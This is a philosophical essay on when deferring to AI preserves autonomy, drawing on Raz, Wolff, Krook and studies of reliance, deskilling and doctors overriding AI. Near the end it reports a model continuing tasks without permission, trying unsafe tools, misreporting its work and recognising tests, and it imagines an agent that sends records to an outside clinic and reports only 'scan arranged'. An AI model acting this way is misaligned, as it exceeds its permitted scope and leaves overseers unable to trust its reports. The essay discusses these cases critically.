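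A little evidence suggests that people treat personal questions differently. In a survey that Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, worked on with colleagues, people were willing to rely on a language model for legal advice about property, tax, tenancy and traffic, but not about divorce or civil proceedings. Krook suggests that divorce and civil proceedings may be more personal. They might also just seem more complicated, and what people say they are willing to do may differ from what they do. Some people clearly do rely on AI for personal questions, including the users mentioned earlier who asked Claude for permission to make basic decisions.

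Being able to trade away your own autonomy doesn't mean that anyone else may trade it away for you. Suppose a university used an AI to assign careers to its graduates and made them accept the results. Most might end up in jobs that suited them better than those they would have chosen. But Raz thinks coercion can insult people by treating them as unable to run their own lives, even when it takes little away from them. He allows exceptions, such as when the options are trivial or when coercion helps people become more autonomous. A choice of career isn't trivial, and his independence condition protects that sort of choice.

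So an objection based on personal autonomy limits what an AI could have authority over, but it doesn't show that an AI can only advise. It gives the man with diabetes no reason to reject any authority the system may have over his insulin doses.

The case against a machine that keeps people from doing wrong can also depend on which kind of autonomy is at stake. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of what is good, so a person loses nothing important when she loses the option of being cruel to animals. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that this is too strong. But if Raz is right, a woman whose phone blocks every cruel message she tries to send keeps all the personal autonomy worth having. Someone who cares about moral autonomy has more reason to object, because the woman no longer has to decide for herself whether to be kind.

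### Whether anything could make up for lost autonomy

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that AI would threaten human autonomy even if it always acted in people's best interests. As it got smarter, people would hand over more decisions, lose the skill of making them, and end up like adults under a conservatorship, in which a judge puts a guardian in charge of someone's affairs. He assumes that losing autonomy is an existential threat "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

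He seems to mean personal autonomy. He defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life without external control, and his examples include letting an AI choose one's dinner, one's job and the people one dates. He says autonomy also matters to moral responsibility, but doesn't claim that people have a duty to work out right and wrong for themselves.

Understood this way, Krook's claim is false for small losses of autonomy, as one of his own examples shows. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. A passenger gives up steering and braking, which seems well worth it for a much lower chance of injury. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take you to your best friend's birthday party because the weather is hazardous. This takes away more autonomy, since the car now decides where you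 go as well as how you get there. Even so, a sensible person might accept a few refusals a year in return for that much safety.

Krook could say that he means a total loss of autonomy, which he compares to slavery. Defenders of slavery in the American South claimed that slaves were happy and that this made up for their lack of freedom. Krook answers that people who have lost their freedom can't be truly happy. But if he is right, the slaves weren't truly happy, so their case can't show that happiness would fail to make up for lost freedom. To test his claim, he needs an example of someone who is truly happy without autonomy.

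Slavery would be wrong even if such a person existed, but much of the wrong is that slaveholders kept people by force and had no right to. A woman who chose to follow an AI and could switch it off might be making a terrible mistake with her life, but nobody would be wronging her in that way.

Krook also says that once AI is much smarter than people, it will be "illogical" for them to make their own decisions and get worse results. This seems inconsistent with his view that nothing can compensate for lost autonomy. If he is right about that, keeping one's autonomy is the logical choice no matter how good the AI's results are. Perhaps he means that it will *seem* illogical to people who forget to count autonomy among the results.

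A better version of his argument would treat personal autonomy as a good that becomes more valuable as people have less of it. Suppose a woman can hand over ten areas of her life, starting with the least important. She gains 5 units of benefit from each, but loses 1 unit of autonomy with the first, 2 with the second, and so on up to 10. After five areas she has gained 25 units and lost 15, a net gain of 10. After all ten she has gained 50 and lost 55, and would have been better off handing over nothing. If she assumed that she would lose as little with every area as with the first, she would hand over far too many.

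The harm may also appear late. Krook cites research in which students who outsourced their work to ChatGPT procrastinated more, reported more memory loss and got worse results. This is weak evidence about life decisions, and students who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT most. But if people get worse at choosing when they stop practising, a woman who hands over her big decisions at twenty may find at forty that she can't make them well. She would then have lost one of Raz's conditions of autonomy, the ability to plan her own life, and taking the decisions back would be much harder than switching off the AI.

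A person who values autonomy highly and notices that they are losing it has enough reason to stop deferring to the AI, even if autonomy doesn't outweigh every other value.

Krook's claim would be more plausible if it were about moral autonomy, because the money a juror gets for selling her vote doesn't make up for selling it. But most of the decisions he expects people to hand over, such as what to wear and whom to date, aren't moral questions. An AI that made only those decisions could take over a large part of someone's life and still leave her to judge right and wrong for herself.

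## Whether one can choose to defer and stay autonomous

A woman who decides to follow an AI has at least made that decision herself. It seems odd to say that she gave up her autonomy if she compared the AI's record with her own and acted on good reasons to trust it. Raz defends authority this way, since he thinks people can use their own judgment to decide whose judgment to follow.

### Promises, ropes and orchestras

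People bind themselves all the time, and doing so often looks like a use of autonomy. On Monday, a man promises to drive his friend to the airport on Friday. When Friday comes, he would rather stay in bed, but he treats the question as settled. If he couldn't bind himself like this, nobody could rely on him, and he could do less with his life.

Ulysses did more than make a promise. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be released. He had no control over the ship while the Sirens sang, but the crew were carrying out his plan. If they had untied him, they would have overridden his considered choice in favor of one he would have regretted if he had survived.

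A violinist who joins an orchestra agrees to play at the conductor's tempo. She may think he takes the slow movement too slowly, but she plays it at his speed, because eighty musicians each following their own judgment couldn't perform a symphony. She wanted to play in an orchestra, and following a conductor is part of doing that.

Ulysses is a poor model for following an AI, because at the mast he is held to his own earlier judgment. The man with the car also knew what he was agreeing to. The violinist is a better model, since she doesn't know in advance what the conductor will ask for. But she follows him mainly so that everyone plays together, and a doctor treating one patient has no such reason to follow an AI.

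### Chosen, but still given up

Wolff agrees that people can choose to defer and that doing so is sometimes reasonable, but he denies that choosing it keeps them autonomous. In his view, people "can forfeit their autonomy at will", and someone who promises to obey a parliament becomes its willing subject. He points out that citizens could just as well promise to obey a king, or a dictator chosen by lot each day. They might promise freely, but they would hardly be governing themselves when they obeyed.

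He is right that a free choice doesn't make everything that follows from it free. Someone may freely take a sleeping pill, but an hour later they are asleep and can't make choices. So the doctor's decision to follow an AI can be fully autonomous without making each later act of deference autonomous.

A person can have an autonomous life without exercising autonomy at every moment, just as she can have an active life without being awake all the time. The reply to Wolff is better if it is about her life as a whole. On that version, she can defer and remain autonomous overall, provided that she can go on running her life afterwards. Wolff allows for something like this when he says that people can forfeit autonomy about a single question or all of them, for a limited time or for life.

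### Whether the argument would rule out promises

Simmons's objection about promises to friends also applies here. If a citizen loses her autonomy by promising to obey, then the man lost his autonomy about Friday morning when he promised a lift.

Wolff accepts that promises bind people, which is awkward for his view. If each promise reduces a person's autonomy, and everyone has a duty to be as autonomous as possible, people should avoid making promises whenever they can. That is hard to believe, because someone who never promised anything would be a worse friend and probably no freer.

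Ward replies that a promise to obey the state leaves its terms open. This reply protects promises with definite terms, but many ordinary promises don't have them. A woman who takes a job agrees to do tasks her manager hasn't thought of yet. A man who looks after his sister's children for a week may promise to do whatever she asks about their meals and bedtimes.

If the argument is sound as it stands, it counts against many binding promises, including some that nobody objects to. More plausibly, an open-ended promise can be acceptable if it has the right limits, in which case so can a decision to follow an AI.

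### Selling oneself into slavery

The clearest example of a promise without such limits is a man's contract to become someone's slave for life, perhaps in return for money for his family. Rousseau argued that such a contract is void, because a man who gives up all his liberty takes the morality out of everything he does. Wolff agrees that the man can't sign away his moral responsibility, but thinks the man can certainly put himself in a position of "mindless obedience".

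John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), thought the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. People should be left to make their own choices, even bad ones, out of respect for their liberty, but this man would give up all future use of his liberty in a single act. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free "not to be free". He extended this reasoning beyond slavery, suggesting that people should perhaps have some freedom to back out of every agreement except those about money.

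Mill's argument gives the doctor no reason to stop following her AI, since she can make a different choice tomorrow. But she differs from the slave in other ways too, and it isn't obvious which differences matter.

One difference is that she defers only about treatments, while the slave obeys about everything. Limited scope helps preserve autonomy, but it isn't enough. A woman who let an AI decide, once and for all, whether she would ever have children would defer on only one question, but she would give up far more autonomy than a tourist who lets a guide plan every hour of his weekend.

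Better information isn't enough to keep someone autonomous either. Before selling himself into slavery, a man might read the contract carefully and live on the estate for a year to learn exactly what his days will be like. That knowledge would still give him no control over what happens after he signs. Information does matter to whether the original choice was his own. A doctor who adopted an AI because of faked test results could fairly say that she never chose to follow a system like that one.

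The power to withdraw makes a bigger difference. If the slave could leave at any time, with wages and somewhere to go, he would be an employee with a terrible job. People can do without this power for a while, as Ulysses did and patients do under anaesthetic. They soon get control back, and they couldn't get what they wanted without giving it up.

But people must be able to use the power. Wolff quotes Rousseau's remark that the English are free only while they are electing members of parliament, and "are nothing" the rest of the time. This is an exaggeration, but a right to change one's rulers every few years is compatible with a lot of subjection in between. And if a master tells a slave after thirty years that he may go, the slave may be unable to leave because he has no money, no trade and no friends outside the estate.

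A person also needs to know when to withdraw, which requires some monitoring. Monitoring is useless without the power to leave, since a slave may watch his master closely and still be unable to go. But a person who could leave and never considers it is not much better off than one who can't. The doctor's monitoring needn't take long. She could follow up twenty random cases a month and reconsider deferring if the AI was wrong in four or more. If the AI is still right 95 per cent of the time, she will have a false alarm in fewer than 2 months out of 100. If an update has cut its success rate to 75 per cent, she has a 77 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and about a 95 per cent chance within two.

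Deference to an AI is acceptable, rather than a surrender of autonomy, mainly when the person can actually withdraw it and monitors the AI well enough to know when to do so. Both are easier to maintain when the person defers on only a limited range of decisions.

Being able to stop deferring at any time answers the worry about personal autonomy better than the worry about moral autonomy. A juror who copies her neighbour's vote neglects her duty, even if she could change her mind at any moment before the verdict. If people have a duty to work out moral questions for themselves, being able to start later doesn't excuse them for not doing it now.

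### The Claude Boys

In late 2024, a post on X described the Claude Boys, a group of high school students who "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". They supposedly carried an AI everywhere and constantly asked it what to do. The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* treats them as a warning about deferring to AI, but acknowledges that the post was a joke. The essay doesn't identify any school or student, and the picture in the post was apparently altered from an earlier one about "coin boys". According to the essay, hundreds of people online then took up the identity, adopted the motto and set up websites. It is unclear whether anyone lived by the motto.

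Someone who pledged to obey Claude in everything would fail most of the tests above. He can't know what Claude will tell him to do, and "die by the Claude" suggests that he won't reconsider if things go badly. But he has made the pledge only to himself, so he could drop it whenever he liked, unlike the man who promised his friend a lift, who needs the friend to release him.

The Cosmos Institute warns that the path from guidance to dependence to control is short, and that most people won't notice they have taken it. If so, a pledge that began as a joke could become hard to drop. There is some evidence about whether this happens to people who defer.

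### People who keep coming back

In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues also used Claude to rate users' reliance as none, mild, moderate or severe in conversations from one week in December 2025. In one group of severe cases, users asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first" and worried about running out of messages. Some kept returning after saying they meant to act independently. They could close the app at any time, but some seem to have found it very hard to stay away.

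Users who relied on Claude may also have had little other support. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's support from other people was missing or had broken down, or the user had rejected it. This doesn't show whether relying on Claude drove other people away or loneliness led users to rely on Claude.

Other users did pull back. Some who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude later told it "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers found signs of people acting against their own values in this way in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot may not go back and tell it. These users' regret at least shows that they still had their own judgment to return to. Most users who had adopted false beliefs,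 such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, expressed no regret.

Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Sharma and colleagues saw a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions. So a person who monitors an AI by asking whether she is happy with it may miss the problems she should be looking for.

The study has serious limits as evidence about withdrawal. The researchers saw single conversations and couldn't follow anyone over time, so they couldn't tell whether a user who couldn't get through the day without Claude in December was fine by February. They studied only one company's chatbot, and two of the four researchers worked for that company. Claude's ratings were also rough. They were within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but a severe case rated moderate counts as agreement by that standard.

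Sharma and colleagues don't think deference is harmful in itself, or that losing a skill is always harmful. They give the example of someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. That may be no loss while the GPS works. But if it fails in the middle of an ocean, a sailor who can't use the stars isn't really free to stop relying on it.

### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence about lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers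 compared procedures done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the system was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the system and looked less carefully without it.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, so other explanations are possible. The later patients were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal changes or a trend over time could also have contributed.

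*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports further criticisms of the study. It gave no figures for how long doctors spent looking, and the drop in the average number of adenomas found per procedure wasn't statistically significant. The second criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is more reassuring.

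A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using AI and 27.2 per cent after giving it up. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found almost no change.

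The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, people who stop relying on AI would regain the ability to work alone with practice.

But the Norwegian trial can't establish this. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. The doctors also gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also didn't decline.

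### Losing the will to do without it

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of cause and effect, though they last minutes instead of months. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that already had the answers. They then took the chatbot away without warning and set everyone three more problems.

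In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. The true gap was probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first part, and the chatbot had helped some weak participants to stay in. To avoid this, the researchers tested people beforehand in a second experiment, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People who had used the chatbot also skipped more problems in both experiments, although in the second the difference could easily have been due to chance.

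How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems by themselves, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent. The researchers didn't assign people to these groups, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although both groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

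Nobody had a strong reason to try, since wrong answers had no penalty and the session took about fifteen minutes. A doctor whose patient needed her might try harder. Still, it is a little worrying that such brief help had any effect.

People may also misjudge how well they would manage without an AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who solved logic puzzles with AI later did worse on their own than their assisted results suggested. Those who had never asked for help later did slightly better than their earlier results suggested. Because people chose whether to use the AI, the study doesn't show that using it made anyone worse. But someone who judges her ability by her assisted work will probably think it is easier to stop relying on the AI than it is.

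A loss of skill can also make it reasonable to stay with a worse system. Suppose the AI's success rate fell to 75 per cent. The doctor was right 80 per cent of the time when she began following it, and if she still were, she would do better to stop. But if a year of deferring had cut her own rate to 70 per cent, she would do better to carry on. She could still withdraw, and her monitoring would have worked perfectly, but withdrawing would make her patients worse off. She might avoid this by writing down her own answer in some cases before looking at the AI's. She could still follow the AI in all of them, so the practice would not harm her patients.

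## What changes as the AI gets further ahead of the person

A doctor who generally follows an AI system can still overrule it in a particular case. As the system improves, it makes fewer mistakes for her to correct, so more of her overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one. But she also finds it harder to tell how good the system is.

### Overruling a better judge

When the doctor and the system that is right 95 per cent of the time make independent mistakes, as in the earlier example, they disagree in 23 cases out of 100. The system is right in 19 of these and the doctor in 4.

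Suppose she has some ability to tell when the system is wrong. When they disagree, she overrides half of its mistakes and only a fifth of its correct verdicts. Her overrides save 2 patients in 100 from the wrong treatment. But the system is right so often that she also causes 3.8 in 100 to get it, so accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 93.2.

If the system is right 99 per cent of the time and her discernment stays the same, she corrects 0.4 mistakes in every 100 cases and introduces almost 4, so accuracy falls from 99 per cent to 95.4.

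| System's success rate | How often it is right when they disagree | Success rate after her overrides | Success rate if she overrode only its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 59% | 87.6% | 97% |
| 95% | 83% | 93.2% | 99% |
| 99% | 96% | 95.4% | 99.8% |

The same doctor with the same habits improves the results of a system that is right 85 per cent of the time. She starts to make the results worse once the system is right more than about 91 per cent of the time, even though her judgment hasn't got any worse.

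When there are two treatments and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the system helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. It was wrong in about 34 per cent of those cases when its success rate was 95 per cent, and in 9 per cent when its success rate was 99 per cent.

Partial deference is worse than Raz supposed when he rejected it. He expected a person who still overrode the authority to be wrong as often as usual. But the doctor is normally wrong in 20 per cent of cases, and she is wrong in about 66 per cent of those where she overrides the system that is right 95 per cent of the time, because disagreeing with a more accurate system is itself evidence that she has made a mistake.

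A person also needs stronger new evidence to justify overriding a more reliable AI. In the earlier example, a blood test gave a result ten times as likely if the AI was wrong as if it was right. That result justifies overriding the 95 per cent system, because the odds in its favour are only 4.75 to 1 when it and the person disagree. The 99 per cent system starts with odds of almost 25 to 1, so it still has a 71 per cent chance of being right after the same blood test.

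The advice to ignore mistaken directives gets harder to use as the system improves, because the doctor needs stronger evidence to overrule it. The evidence against the system must be about 5 to 1 at a success rate of 95 per cent, 25 to 1 at 99 per cent and 250 to 1 at 99.9 per cent. But strong enough evidence can always meet these standards, so this doesn't damage Hurd's view that directives are only evidence.

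An exclusionary reason, by contrast, would apply no matter how strong the excluded evidence was. Quigley thinks Raz seems committed to saying that a person should defer to a nearly infallible authority even if she had the word of God that it was making one of its rare mistakes. That is very hard to accept. The closest case for the doctor might be discovering that a technician had loaded another patient's scan. The system's record would then have almost no bearing on her own patient, and she should ignore its recommendation.

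### Where the mistakes fall

The doctor's mistakes probably aren't independent of the system's, since some cases are hard for everyone. If she were wrong in every case the system got wrong, they would disagree in 15 cases out of 100 and the system would be right in all 15, so overriding it could only do harm.

It would help the doctor to know which kinds of case the system gets wrong. Suppose that 60 in every 1,000 patients have metal implants that blur their scans. The system does no better than chance on these patients, making 30 mistakes, but makes only 20 among the other 940, so its overall success rate is still 95 per cent. If the doctor decides the implant cases herself, with her usual 80 per cent success rate, and follows the system in all the others, accuracy rises to 96.8 per cent.

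An upgrade that removed the other 20 mistakes would raise the system's success rate to 97 per cent, but she should still decide the implant cases herself. She can be the better judge of some patients even if the system is far better on average, much as Raz's pharmacologist is a better judge of drugs than the law is.

A second AI might also find mistakes that she can't. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested language models on cases based on questions primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, which suggests that different companies' models make partly different mistakes.

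Suppose the doctor has two systems, each right 95 per cent of the time, whose mistakes are independent of each other's and of hers. They agree in 90.5 cases out of 100, and when they do, they are right 99.7 per cent of the time. In the other 9.5 cases, each is as likely to be right as the other, so her own judgment is the best guide. If she breaks these ties and otherwise follows the systems, accuracy rises from 95 to about 97.9 per cent, even though she is a much worse judge than either system. The gain would be smaller if the systems tended to make the same mistakes, as they probably would to some extent.

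### When one mistake is worse than the other

Suppose half of all patients need surgery, and withholding it from someone who needs it is 20 times as bad as operating needlessly. When the system recommends drugs and the doctor favours surgery, she should operate if the chance that the patient needs it is more than 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. With the 95 per cent system, that chance is about 17 per cent, so she should operate even though most such patients will not need it. With the 99 per cent system, it is about 3.9 per cent, so she should give the drugs. This assumes that the system only predicts which treatment the patient needs. If its recommendation already allowed for the stakes, she would be counting them twice.

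A success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are, so Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the harm each recommendation or omission could cause. Following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Over 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. But ignoring the advice isn't necessarily safer, since doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

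### Doctors working with AI

The override arithmetic predicts that people who override a system much better than they are will often make its results worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern in older experiments, which used much weaker systems than today's. People and AI did better together than either did alone when the people were the better judges, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

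More recent trials have also failed to show that doctors with AI reliably beat the AI alone. *AI Consilium (2026)*, a paper on AI second opinions, summarises three randomised trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, the AI helped doctors whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but again the combination didn't clearly beat the AI alone.

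Wu and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind with 101 American doctors, who wrote treatment plans for six cases each. They had no AI for two cases, a GPT-5.4 chatbot for another two, and any tools they liked for the rest. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those that leading models wrote alone. The doctors often left out the chatbot's good suggestions, and some didn't use it at all.

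If the doctors had added all of the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the chatbot did. This looks more hopeful than the override arithmetic, but the tasks differ. A treatment plan can include both the doctor's good ideas and the AI's, whereas a doctor choosing between surgery and drugs has to reject one. People may therefore have more to add to a very capable AI when they can supply what it left out than when they have to choose between its answer and their own.

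Doctors also stick with their own mistakes. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent (2026)*, doctors whose first diagnosis was wrong corrected it with the AI's help in 35 to 47 per cent of cases, depending on the doctor. They stayed wrong in the rest, though the AI may have been wrong in some of those cases too. Sometimes they replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's incorrect one, but for every senior doctor, the corrections outweighed these new errors.

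Doctors can trust a good AI system too little, but simply trusting AI more isn't the solution, because they can also trust a bad system too much. A randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, found that doctors became less accurate when researchers gave them systematically biased AI recommendations. Showing them a visual explanation of each recommendation didn't solve the problem.

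AI may also make doctors worse at noticing when they are wrong. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis (2026)* reports a trial in which 76 doctors diagnosed rare diseases. All had internet access, and some also had an AI. Those with the AI were significantly more accurate, but still got only about half of the cases right. When they were wrong, they were more often highly confident than the doctors without it. That finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, help from an AI could make doctors worse at judging when to overrule it.

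All of these studies scored answers to written cases or diagnostic tasks and didn't measure patient outcomes. They suggest only that adding a doctor to a strong system doesn't automatically improve its results. They don't show that doctors should never overrule such a system, because even a doctor who is bad at overriding in general may do it well for patients with implants.

### Checking a system one can't match

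The arithmetic assumes that the system's success rate is known, but someone has to find it out. Under Raz's knowability condition, the system can have authority over the doctor only if she can discover through reasonable inquiry that it meets his other conditions.

According to *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021), Raz thinks that how much inquiry is reasonable depends on how much people stand to gain by following the authority. So the doctor should investigate a system more thoroughly if it promises a large improvement than if it promises a small one. This makes sense, but the people who would have to investigate most are those furthest behind the system, who may be least able to do it.

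Placani argues that a person who is unsure what she has most reason to do can't easily test whether an authority is helping her do it. It seems to follow that less able people are worse at such tests in at least one common situation, though Placani doesn't claim this. Suppose a doctor has no record of how patients did and can only compare the system's answers with her own. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, she will agree with a 95 per cent system in 77 per cent of cases and with a 75 per cent system in 65 per cent. A doctor who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with them in 59 and 55 per cent of cases, and would need roughly ten times as many cases as the first doctor to tell the two systems apart. A doctor whose guesses were no better than a coin toss would agree with every system half the time, so she couldn't tell from this comparison which was more reliable.

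Even the doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time would struggle to tell an excellent system from a very good one. She would agree with a system that is 99 per cent accurate in 79.4 per cent of cases, and with one that is 95 per cent accurate in 77 per cent. She would need well over a thousand cases to distinguish that difference from luck.

If she has records of what happened to patients, her own skill matters much less, because she only has to count the system's mistakes. But rare mistakes take longer to count. Suppose the system's accuracy falls from 99 to 97 per cent. It now makes three times as many mistakes, but if she follows up twenty random cases a month, she won't see any mistakes in more than half the months.

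A hospital group with thousands of cases would notice the change much sooner. So as the system improves, the doctor has to rely more and more on other people's tests. This seems compatible with Raz's condition, since reading a trustworthy report is a reasonable way to find something out. But she also needs reasons to trust the testers, as well as the system.

Wu and colleagues kept some of their test cases private because AI models might have learned the public ones. To see whether they could detect this, they had two models memorise the public cases. Both models then got nearly perfect scores on those cases but not on the private ones. The researchers also altered details that didn't affect the correct advice, and every model did worse on the altered cases.

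Even a less able doctor can make a similar check by entering the same facts in a different order, as in the earlier example. But a system can be consistently wrong, and it may take expertise to tell whether an alteration is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues relied on specialists to confirm that theirs were.

Placani raises another objection, based on the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. Suppose the doctor treats patients better when she follows the system's recommendations as if they were binding. Placani argues that this gives her a reason to act as if the system had legitimate authority, but not necessarily a reason to believe that it does.

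Raz could reply that legitimate authority consists largely in improving people's actions in this way, so there is little more to believe. This reply depends on his account of authority being right. But the doctor can treat her patient without settling the matter, since she can follow the system as a complier.

More testing can't resolve every doubt about Raz's conditions. Placani notes that Raz conceded that acting well and deciding for oneself may sometimes be impossible to compare, in which case it is undetermined whether a person is subject to authority. For example, a woman might be unable to say whether finding a more suitable husband would matter more than choosing him herself. Improving a matchmaking system's accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent wouldn't make that comparison easier.

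### Skill and fidelity

A system can also be very good at the wrong task. Suppose its developers trained it to find the treatment that gives the longest survival. Of every 100 patients, 10 have most reason to want a different treatment, because they would give up a few months of life to avoid severe nausea. If the system identifies the longest-survival treatment 95 per cent of the time, it recommends the right treatment for these ten patients only when it makes a mistake, which is 5 per cent of the time. If its accuracy rises to 99 per cent, that falls to 1 per cent.

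Most patients still benefit from the upgrade. The system's overall success rate, judged by what each patient has most reason to want, rises from 86 to about 89 per cent. But the ten patients do worse *because* the system has become more skilful. A 95 per cent system that took every patient's priorities into account would be better than a 99 per cent system that optimised only for survival.

Fidelity, in this sense, means working from the reasons of the people a system serves, as Raz's dependence thesis requires of authorities, and staying within the limits they set. The doctor may be much better at spotting failures of fidelity than failures of skill. She can learn that her patient dreads nausea by asking him, even if the system reads scans better than she does.

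A recent AI model shows that skill can improve while fidelity gets worse. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to do complex tasks with less human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. Yet Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them.

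These two changes may be connected. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. To be useful, a model has to keep going when something goes wrong, but it becomes dangerous if it treats a user's restrictions as obstacles too. This was a single model, and the reports don't give failure rates. Its behaviour doesn't show that every improvement in skill reduces fidelity, or that a system built only to read scans would have the same problem.

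In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says that the new model and a lighter version, Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

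The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was testing it. This makes Raz's knowability condition harder to meet, because a model that can recognise a test might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. A good test record would then be weaker evidence that people should rely on it.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI agent to arrange an urgent scan using only the hospital's booking system. The hospital has no free appointments, so the agent sends the patient's records to an outside clinic, which offers an appointment the next day. The agent reports "scan arranged" and doesn't mention that the hospital was full or that it used another clinic. If the doctor judges the agent by how many scans it arranges, she will count this as a success. To find out that it broke her instructions, she would have to check where the records were sent instead of relying on the agent's report.

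## Whether believing an AI differs from obeying it

When the doctor reads "scan arranged" and believes it, she isn't obeying anyone, since the agent hasn't told her to do anything. But her belief makes her stop looking for an appointment, just as an order from someone in charge would. People who say an AI may advise but not command presumably hope this rule will keep human judgment in control. It will only if people use more of their own judgment when they believe an AI than when they obey one.

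### Anarchism about belief

Imagine a climate scientist tells a man that the planet is warming, although the winters where he lives seem to be getting colder. Without arguing, she expects him to set aside his own impression because she knows more. Benjamin McMyler (2014), in *Theoretical Anarchism*, points out that this looks much like what a commander expects. If the man studies her data and comes to agree, he believes what she says without believing *her*. Wolff made the same point about obeying commands.

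According to McMyler, philosophical anarchists deny that anyone can have a reason to act that requires suspending their own judgment. Theoretical anarchism is the same claim about reasons to believe. McMyler thinks most philosophers of knowledge implicitly accept it, because they treat an expert's word as evidence that listeners use in making up their own minds. Yet most political philosophers reject anarchism about action. He argues that we should accept both views or reject both, unless someone can find a relevant difference between belief and action.

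William Godwin, an early philosophical anarchist, accepted both. He thought nobody could know a theorem about triangles merely because Euclid had said it was true. Hurd is happy to rely on experts, but she too seems to accept both in McMyler's sense, because she thinks people should add advice to their other evidence.

Linda Zagzebski rejects theoretical anarchism. Her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* adapts Raz's account of practical authority to belief. On her version of pre-emption, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it, and this reason replaces my other reasons. This holds if I conscientiously judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive my later reflection than a belief I form myself. Raz agreed that people benefit from expert advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence.

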